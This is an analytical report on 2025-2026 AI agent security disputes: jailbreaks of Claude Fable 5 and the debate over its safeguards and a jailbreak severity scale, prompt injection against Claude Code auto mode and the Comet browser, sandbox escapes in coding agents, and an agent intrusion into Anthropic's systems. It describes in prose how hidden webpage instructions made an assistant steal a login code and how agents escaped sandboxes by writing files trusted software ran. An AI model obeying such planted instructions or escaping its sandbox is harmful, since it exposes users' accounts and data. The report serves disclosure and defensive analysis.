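Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", a label for findings a company does not intend to treat as vulnerabilities. According to Rehberger's paraphrase of their private exchange, which The Next Web reproduces, Anthropic said auto mode exists for convenience and its classifier makes a best effort but is, in his words, "not a security guarantee". By his account, Anthropic does not expect the classifier to catch a determined attacker's chain of harmless-looking steps, and says the real protection has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network access. Anthropic did not respond to The Register, which first reported the story, and The Next Web found no later public statement.

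The reply is technically right, and Anthropic had said much the same in March, when it recommended isolated environments. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* defends the reply as "the correct mental model" and adds that "most of us have been carrying the wrong one". The post is part of a detailed guide to Claude Code. If Crosley thinks most users misunderstood what auto mode promises, the launch material probably did not explain it well.

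### Safer than whom, and against what

Auto mode can be both "safer than the average user" and "breakable by a determined attacker". The first claim is about ordinary sessions, where the main danger is that Claude does something rash and a tired person approves it, and the evidence for it is good. Manual approval might not have stopped Rehberger's attack either, because a person who saw its steps one by one would have had little reason to refuse any of them, but nobody has tested this.

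The staff's phrase "pretty much mitigated every attack", however, is incompatible with a reply that leaves a whole class of attacks outside the classifier's job. So is "defeating the lethal trifecta", unless one reads it as a joke about a title. Neither phrase appeared in Anthropic's post, but people who follow Claude Code closely would have seen both in the same week.

Readers of the launch post would mostly have taken away the first claim, which is in the opening lines and the charts. The limits come near the end of a 16-minute read, where Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic did not mention determined attackers there, and the post dropped the March advice to use isolated environments. *Running auto mode in production*, a companion piece from Anthropic, says auto mode preserved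 one customer's speed "without sacrificing control or security".

The press repeated the message with varying degrees of doubt. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, said users would see fewer prompts "while retaining security checks". Begeek's *Claude Code : l'IA d'Anthropic va désormais décider sans vous demander la permission* (2026) reported the finding that auto mode catches more harmful actions than people do, but called the change a real gamble on security.

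The change of default also affected the people for whom Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression", those who read every request carefully. They had not needed to choose manual approval because it was the default. From 14 August, they got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode unless they changed it back. The tester study suggests that there are few of them, but they are likely to include the people working on systems where a mistake would do the most harm, and they cannot decide what to do from an average over all users.

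A default also matters more than an option because its users are less likely to have read about the risks. In March, a user had to seek out auto mode and would probably have read something about its risks first. Most people who start in it now will never have seen a miss rate.

Anthropic kept extending auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. A downloaded project cannot switch it on through its own settings file, which closes one obvious route for an attacker. On 22 October, about two months after Rehberger published his attack, Anthropic announced in a note added to the August post that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic said the data in the post applied only to Claude Code. For everyone else, it described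 the check in one line: "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked".

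## Claude Fable 5: a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had to guard against misuse by users themselves, whereas the earlier disputes involved outsiders trying to turn an agent against its user. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. According to Anthropic's system card, the model without safeguards wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 88.4% of trials in a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The case for selling Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on how hard its safeguards were to bypass.

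The main safeguard against hacking works in two stages. A probe screens every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which decides whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

### A thousand hours of testing

Anthropic wrote in the launch post that an outside bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The system card defines a universal jailbreak for hacking as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, whereas a narrow, or task-specific, jailbreak unblocks a single task. Universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic more because an attacker can reuse one for every step of an attack and against every target.

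Anthropic added that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". It wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch an attacker before they did much harm, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

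The 1,000 hours of public bounty testing cited in the launch post are less impressive given the details in the system card. Contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Anthropic estimated the total as "on the order of" 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts, or about 36 seconds per attempt. Contestants also couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. In a private contest on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

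Experts with more time did better. Trajectory Labs, which later tested Claude Code's auto mode, used Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* notes that this involved an earlier version of the safeguards, but Trajectory Labs then spent five days adapting the attack to the launch version. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of a complex, realistic task "on our production system". This is consistent with Trajectory Labs' result, since the production system was Fable 5 and the test used Opus 4.8, but the launch post did not mention the result.

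Even so, the safeguards performed well in an internal test. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete a short hacking task, and it could back up and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded on about 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so the 5% completed with Fable 5 may not have been very useful to a criminal.

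### What the UK institute reported

AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5, and Anthropic published AISI's findings in the system card. Within a few hours, AISI's red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, where it "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". The team could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, but was working on changes that might achieve this. Testing was still going on when the model launched.

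"Made progress towards one" is a fair summary, though it leaves out how quickly AISI achieved the first part. Whether AISI already had a universal jailbreak for single questions depends on the definition. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a universal jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, as a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information through the many exchanges a harmful project requires. AISI's first result was broader than a single task, but AISI did not call it universal. Anthropic limited its claim about outside red-teaming organisations to "long-form agentic tasks".

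There is good reason to care most about long tasks, because a jailbroken agent can do much of the work of an attack, while a person who gets one answer about an exploit still has to carry out the attack. Anthropic weighted its classifiers' training data towards long tasks for this reason. It wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI bypassed them within hours on single questions. It had partly bypassed them on long tasks after about two days, when it wrote its account.

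AISI warned that its Fable 5 times could not be compared with its tests of other models or treated as a measure of relative robustness. It had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. Davies had reported of AISI's earlier tests that his team broke every system, although the time needed for some rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The UK government described an increase from minutes to several hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that in May 2026 the red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

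As of late October 2026, AISI's blog had no post about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for printing the institute's statement, including the unflattering parts, but a statement made for a launch-day document could only cover the first few days.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, as well as what he said were the model's internal instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic responded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. The company also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had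 bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

Claude Fable 5 is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers monitor the conversation. Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, which Anthropic called a known weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic's main argument was that this does not switch off the classifiers. It said a true jailbreak would have to defeat its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

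Anthropic was using "jailbreak" in a much narrower sense than usual. Three weeks later, it listed training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of Fable 5's safety mechanisms, so Pliny did get past a safeguard, though not the one the launch claim depended on. Calling his result a harmless jailbreak would have been easier to defend than denying that it was a jailbreak.

Others used the word "jailbreak" more freely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the restriction as bypassed. 0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreaks and sells a scanner based on them, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on launch day. Eleven worked, compared with 91 against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. Both sides can cite this result, since some known jailbreaks still worked, but far fewer than on the earlier models.

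### The Amazon report and the export-control order

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

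According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic later said the source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. 0DIN blamed the order on Pliny's post, but Anthropic's account does not support that.

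The letter gave little detail, so the clearest case for the government's concern comes from a Center for AI Safety newsletter, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The newsletter points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to remove, anyone with a subscription would have something close to Mythos 5, and governments intervene over risks of that size in other technologies. The argument depends on the safeguards being easy to remove, and the public evidence suggests they were hard to remove, since Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one attack. But officials who have just heard about one gap don't yet know how many others there are.

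Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also warned that recalling models over such a finding "would essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI's record supports that warning, because a rule against selling any model with a known jailbreak would have covered every system Davies's team had tested. But a government could reasonably apply a stricter rule to a model with Mythos 5's abilities than to one that can hardly write an exploit.

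In the same statement, Anthropic restated its testing claim as "thousands of hours in total", up from "over 1,000 hours" in the launch post. The new figure covered work by the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's internal teams. Quartz (2026) repeated the new figure without mentioning the internal teams, which made the testing sound more independent than it was.

### A safeguard that failed without helping an attacker

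Katie Moussouris, a security researcher known for her work on bug bounties, argued that the Amazon report showed defensive work because finding flaws is the first step in fixing them. Anthropic made the same point. Its first statement mentioned only that the model had found known flaws, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

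In early July, Anthropic published a list that sorts hacking-related requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Exploit development is in the second, "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block even though security professionals do such work every day. The July post also states that "we block the automatic generation of exploits". Finding flaws that other models can find is in the third category, where the classifiers allow many requests and block others as a precaution. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* is therefore right that the safeguards were supposed to block exploit development.

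Anthropic's better argument is that the failure gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, not what someone else could have got with the same technique. If the technique worked only on requests that looked harmless to the classifier, Anthropic was right to call the problem minor. If it would also have worked on a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find, Haiku's ability to match the easy example wouldn't show that the problem was minor. Trying the technique on harder targets would help settle the question, but Anthropic did not report having done so. It did write that the technique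 exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, a claim that may rest on more testing than it described.

In the June post, Anthropic also divided jailbreaks into three groups, where the system card had two. "Minor" jailbreaks unblock requests that are probably harmless or sometimes ambiguous, narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unblock an entire class. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as minor. That label fits the Amazon finding if the comparison with weaker models is accurate. It is much harder to apply to AISI's finding, because AISI said its jailbreak had enabled several steps of "malicious" activity by an agent.

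### The return, and what the US testers concluded

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases", and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

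That percentage measures how well Anthropic blocked one known technique. The company trained the classifier on the behaviour described in the report, so a high figure was to be expected. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made, or whether anyone had changed the technique to get round the new classifier.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and the company did not quote CAISI or give the number of attempts, the success rate or the time the testers had. Without those details, "extraordinarily strong" could mean that CAISI never broke the safeguards or that it needed, for example, a week to do so.

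AISI's findings on Fable 5 also reached the public through Anthropic, but in the institute's own words and with its caveats. CAISI does publish results under its own name. In summer 2026, it and AISI released a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of another model, Kimi K3. When the controls ended, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted on X about the government's work on Fable 5, but his post is not a substitute for test results.

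If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI judged even the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, to be extraordinarily strong. That is possible, since a strong defence can have a narrow gap. It also suggests that, at least by the end of June, the government's own testers did not regard the Amazon report as evidence of general weakness.

### "Speed bumps" and false alarms

Some critics objected to the whole approach. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the dangerous abilities remain in the model and the protections are added on top. Maor called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers but unlikely to stop those with time, money and motivation.

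Anthropic would probably accept most of that, since it had written that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly. The disagreement is about whether slowing an attacker is enough. That depends on whether Anthropic notices the attempt in time, and in its June posts it gave no figure for how quickly its monitoring detects a working jailbreak.

Removing the abilities themselves would be difficult because attackers and the programmers who fix flaws use the same skill to find them. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models worked well, but that the effect did not necessarily last through further training. Anyone can download and retrain the models in that study, which is not the case with Fable 5.

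Classifiers inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier should then unlock only something within that margin. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, and the security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but that average includes users who never ask about security.

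The classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report made this worse by flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had therefore made the product less useful to programmers in response to a report that it said gave attackers nothing. It may have had little choice while the export controls were in force.

At launch, Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later loosened the biology classifier so that it triggered on far fewer harmless questions.

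### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. For flaws in ordinary software, it has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates them from 0 to 10. In early July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

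Anthropic's scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding that is merely informational to CJS-4 for a critical one. The three in between are low, medium and high, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To reach a level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
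- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret scores zero.

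The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to an initial level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers found the flaw in late 2021, and gives its CVSS score as 10, the maximum. If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because only the attacker would have known about this way into a vast number of systems.

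The assessor would then score the other three axes. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth score would have been zero, lowering the total. The assessor could still have raised the final level, since Anthropic lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today, and the model finds Log4Shell again. The model has done the same thing as before, but every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS rates the flaw itself, while CJS rates what the jailbroken model adds to an attacker's existing tools.

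### Who chooses the baseline

Anthropic says the finding in the Amazon report involved no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. An obvious objection is that Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of a damaging dispute over a jailbreak, and the rule that ends the scoring early matches the argument it had made in its own defence.

Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make the rule wrong. An attacker gains nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5 to do what an unmodified Haiku will do, and a scale that ignored this would lead developers to spend time on harmless findings. Software makers such as Microsoft also publish CVSS scores for flaws in their own products. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison, and outsiders could use all of them, so anyone who had the Amazon report could repeat the test and contradict the company if it was wrong.

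The objection is stronger where the rule requires judgement. An assessor has to decide whether to score what the reporter demonstrated or what others could do with the technique. A responsible researcher usually demonstrates a jailbreak on something harmless, such as an old flaw in a test program. The jailbreak would score zero if the assessor looked only at that demonstration. The draft allows an assessor to raise a level, but it isn't clear whether this applies once a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring.

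The ban on lowering a level doesn't help much either, because most of the room for a favourable judgement is in the first axis, where a single zero cancels everything else.

The baseline also rises over time, and Anthropic helps to raise it. Five of the eight models in its exploit comparison were its own. Each time a developer releases a more capable model, more of what a jailbroken Fable 5 can do becomes available elsewhere, so the same jailbreak gets a lower score. The scale correctly measures what one jailbreak adds on a given day, but it cannot show whether the baseline itself has become dangerous. If every developer judges jailbreaks this way, the hacking abilities open to everyone could grow a great deal without any jailbreak ever rating above CJS-0.

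Most of these problems would be smaller if someone other than the developer did the scoring. Anthropic invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme for outsiders to submit jailbreaks, but it reviews the submissions itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google know the subject well, and Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak that started the dispute, but all three develop or sell AI models and would benefit from a lenient scale.

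### Later tests and a change of wording

Outside tests after the launch mostly support the claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and that it found no universal jailbreak of either for less than an estimated $14,000. The costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. This is close to a direct test of Anthropic's stated goal of making jailbreaks costly, but a criminal gang that earns millions from ransomware can afford to spend far more than $14,000.

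*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fable 5 resisted most of them, but attacks that adapted to its answers exposed a larger gap in its defenses than the headline figures suggest.

By September 2026 Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, and had changed its claim. It wrote in the new model's system card that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". The phrase matches the top level of the CJS scale, so Anthropic seems to have begun using the scale, or at least its vocabulary, in its own security claims. Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than Claude Opus 5's.

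Anthropic's September claim is weaker than its June claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak. The September wording would allow for a universal jailbreak, because one that was hard to use and known only to a trusted reporter might rate below critical. It would also allow for any number of jailbreaks rated high.

AISI had come close to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within days, but it had less chance to test the new claim. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, without first submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. The institute could still test the model after release, but too late to change the safeguards before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*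 points out.

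## Comet, Antigravity and the Cathedral intrusion: disputes over researchers' reports

Unlike AISI, most people who find flaws in agents have no arrangement with the company. They can report a flaw through its process for outsiders or publish without doing so.

### From private report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher checks the company's policy for which products and kinds of flaw are in scope, then privately sends a description of the flaw with steps for reproducing it. The company's staff triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether they already know about it and judging how severe it is, then pass it to engineers or close it. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay for qualifying reports, usually only the first report of each flaw. A confirmed flaw may get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue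 that helps customers work out whether they need an update. The findings are normally published only after these steps.

The disclosure process worked for a flaw that Pillar Security found in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. An attacker could run code on a user's computer even with Secure Mode on, the setting a cautious user would choose. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop.

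Companies can respond very differently to similar flaws. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) described ways around the restrictions on four coding tools. In almost every case, the agent got around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing a file that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe. One flaw in the code editor Cursor got a CVE number and a patch, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a bounty. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

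Triage is harder when the flaw lies in a model's behaviour. Hidden instructions may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so staff may be unable to reproduce an accurately reported flaw. It is also harder to tell when the company has fixed such a flaw.

### Comet: fixes that did not hold

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can act on sites where the user is logged in. In July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet passed webpage text to its model without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the risk in *Agentic Browser Security* by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, then posted both as a reply. An attacker could use the address and code to take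 over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and introduced a first fix, which Brave found incomplete on 28 July. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. A test on 13 August suggested Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after its report. Brave then tested Comet again, found Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported the problem a second time.

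Brave had therefore published details of an attack that was only partly fixed, though its test on 13 August had given it good reason to think the fix was complete.

All these dates come from Brave, which was building its own agent and had examined Comet as a comparison. Chaikin and Sahib disclosed this. Their central finding does not depend on trusting a competitor, because by their account Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and tried to fix it within two days. They did not report how often the attack worked, so readers can't tell how much danger Comet's users were in.

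Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas. Brave had suggested asking users before sensitive actions and keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Atlas's confirmation requests and logged-out mode roughly match these suggestions, but ChatGPT agent already had confirmation requests in July 2025, so OpenAI did not get that idea from Brave's post.

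### SquareX and the charge of "fake security research"

In November 2025 the browser security firm SquareX reported a different kind of flaw in Comet. Comet had a barely documented interface, the MCP API, that let its built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer. Traditional browsers don't let extensions do this. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes a demonstration where a malicious extension impersonated one of the built-in ones and launched ransomware. According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, users could neither see the two built-in extensions nor disable them.

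SquareX said it had notified Perplexity on 4 November and received no reply. It published its findings on 19 November, and Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*.

Perplexity publicly called the report's findings "entirely false" and part of a growing problem of "fake security research", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* reports that Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communication, argued that a person would have to turn on developer mode and install malware by hand to repeat the attack, and that Comet's assistant would play no part in it.

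SquareX answered that three outside researchers had replicated the attack. TechPlugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser* adds that after the update, SquareX's demonstration produced only a message that the local interface was not enabled.

Perplexity had a point that the attack was difficult. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which also sells browser protection, told Security Buzz that the attack had to clear "a significant bar" and was no cause for panic. But the difficulty affects only how severe the flaw was. If the findings had been entirely false, the interface could not have run commands, and Perplexity would have had little reason to disable it. Browsers normally confine a malicious extension, so an interface that let one reach the whole computer made it much more dangerous.

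SquareX also described an attack that did not require developer mode. Perplexity's own website could trigger the interface, so someone who broke into that site might reach every Comet user's computer. This would have been far worse than the demonstrated attack, but it required a serious breach at Perplexity first.

### Antigravity: reports closed as already known

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025. Its agents write code, run commands and use a browser. Within about a week, at least four researchers or firms had published reports of flaws in it.

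Some of these flaws predated Antigravity, which is based on Windsurf, another AI code editor, whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Johann Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found that several still worked in Google's product six months later. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* lists five problems, including two ways to leak data and a default setting that lets the model decide whether a command is safe to run. Google began a public page of known issues after researchers started sending in reports on launch day. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

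The page listed two problems: untrusted text could make the agent leak data or run an attacker's commands. Google asked researchers to report the second problem if the attack worked with automatic command execution switched off.

*Forced Descent* (2025), by Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems, describes an attack on Antigravity. Rules in an attacker's project could make the agent change a settings file outside the project. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command every time it started, even after the user had removed and reinstalled it. Mindgard found no setting that prevented this.

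Mindgard reported the flaw on 19 November. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened its description of the first known issue without notifying Mindgard. The description had mentioned data leaks through one way of displaying formatted text, but now covered "multiple vectors". Mindgard published its findings that day. Google replied that it had filed a bug with the product team, but that the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward.

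Some of Mindgard's complaints are less convincing than others. It argued that the attack was not prompt injection, because Antigravity treats a project's rules as trusted. But a stranger may have written those rules, and the distinction would matter little to a user harmed by instructions hidden in them. Mindgard also wrote that the flaw remained "deliberately unmitigated", although Google had reopened the report four days earlier.

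Mindgard's main objection is sound, because neither known issue described a command that survives reinstallation, and Google had specifically asked on the page for reports of attacks that worked with automatic execution off. As Mindgard pointed out, the wider wording did not cover the flaw either, so the edit doesn't prove that Google was trying to justify its rejection. But Mindgard had reason to be suspicious, because Google did not announce the change.

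### What a list of known issues does for users

A public list can help people protect themselves. Someone who learns that an agent may leak files can keep passwords out of its reach. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so a thief could do little with them. A list also saves researchers from writing up what the company already knows.

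Google put its list on a website for bug hunters, where few ordinary users would look, but it also warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* argues that such a warning is not enough, because the product encourages people to run several agents at once in the background, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for review. PromptArmor thought it "extremely implausible" that users would check every action.

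The list also weakened the incentive to report privately. Willison noted that listed issues did not qualify for a bounty, though Google said it was working on fixes. PromptArmor found four ways to steal data and published them without telling Google first, because Google had already acknowledged the risk. Google therefore had no chance to fix one specific mistake before attackers could read about it. Antigravity's default list of approved web addresses included a public service that lets anyone record the requests sent to it. Removing that entry would have been simple, but knowing that agents can leak data was not enough to identify it.

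It is unclear whether the list covered this attack. The text that Mindgard quoted excluded Antigravity's browser agent, which PromptArmor used to send the stolen data out, so Google might have accepted a report. Willison, however, described the list as covering attacks through the browser agent. Either Google had changed the page or Willison, an experienced reader, had misunderstood it. A date and a change log would have resolved the question, but users would benefit even more from knowing which problems Google planned to fix and when.

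Google's responses to other early reports varied. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (deadbits, 2025) says Google described one finding as expected behaviour or a known issue. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* says Google dismissed one report because the attacker would already need access to the computer, but did not dismiss another.

Google kept its exception for the stricter setting at least until March 2026, when ndevtk quoted it in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026). ndevtk had found that agents could change a project's editor settings without asking, which could lead to code running. Version 2.1.1 of Antigravity, released on 22 June, made agents in strict mode ask before touching the folder for those settings, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*.

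Google seems to treat the strict setting as close to a security boundary, and attacks on the default setting as a risk that users accept. This policy could be reasonable if users knew about it, but most people keep the recommended settings, and PromptArmor's attack worked on someone who had just clicked "next" during installation.

### Cathedral: an intrusion into Anthropic's own systems

The October 2026 dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral concerned Anthropic's internal security rather than a product. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies, had been founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems within that time. The agents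 got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and human resources. Neither side named the suppliers.

The accounts in the table come from Chowdhary and from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post.

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach? | Salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of its sales, HR and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records |
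| What stayed safe? | not given | Customers' conversations with Claude, source code, model weights |
| Did the researchers behave properly? | They kept data access to an absolute minimum | They did not fully follow the bounty rules or disclose everything they had done |
| How serious was it? | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral overstated the national security implications |

The two accounts in the first row barely conflict. Cathedral described the information it saw, while Anthropic described the systems that held it, and "limited parts" of an HR system can include salaries. Outsiders cannot judge how much the Slack messages matter without knowing what they contained. Internal discussion of unreleased models could be valuable to a rival or a foreign government even if the models themselves were safe.

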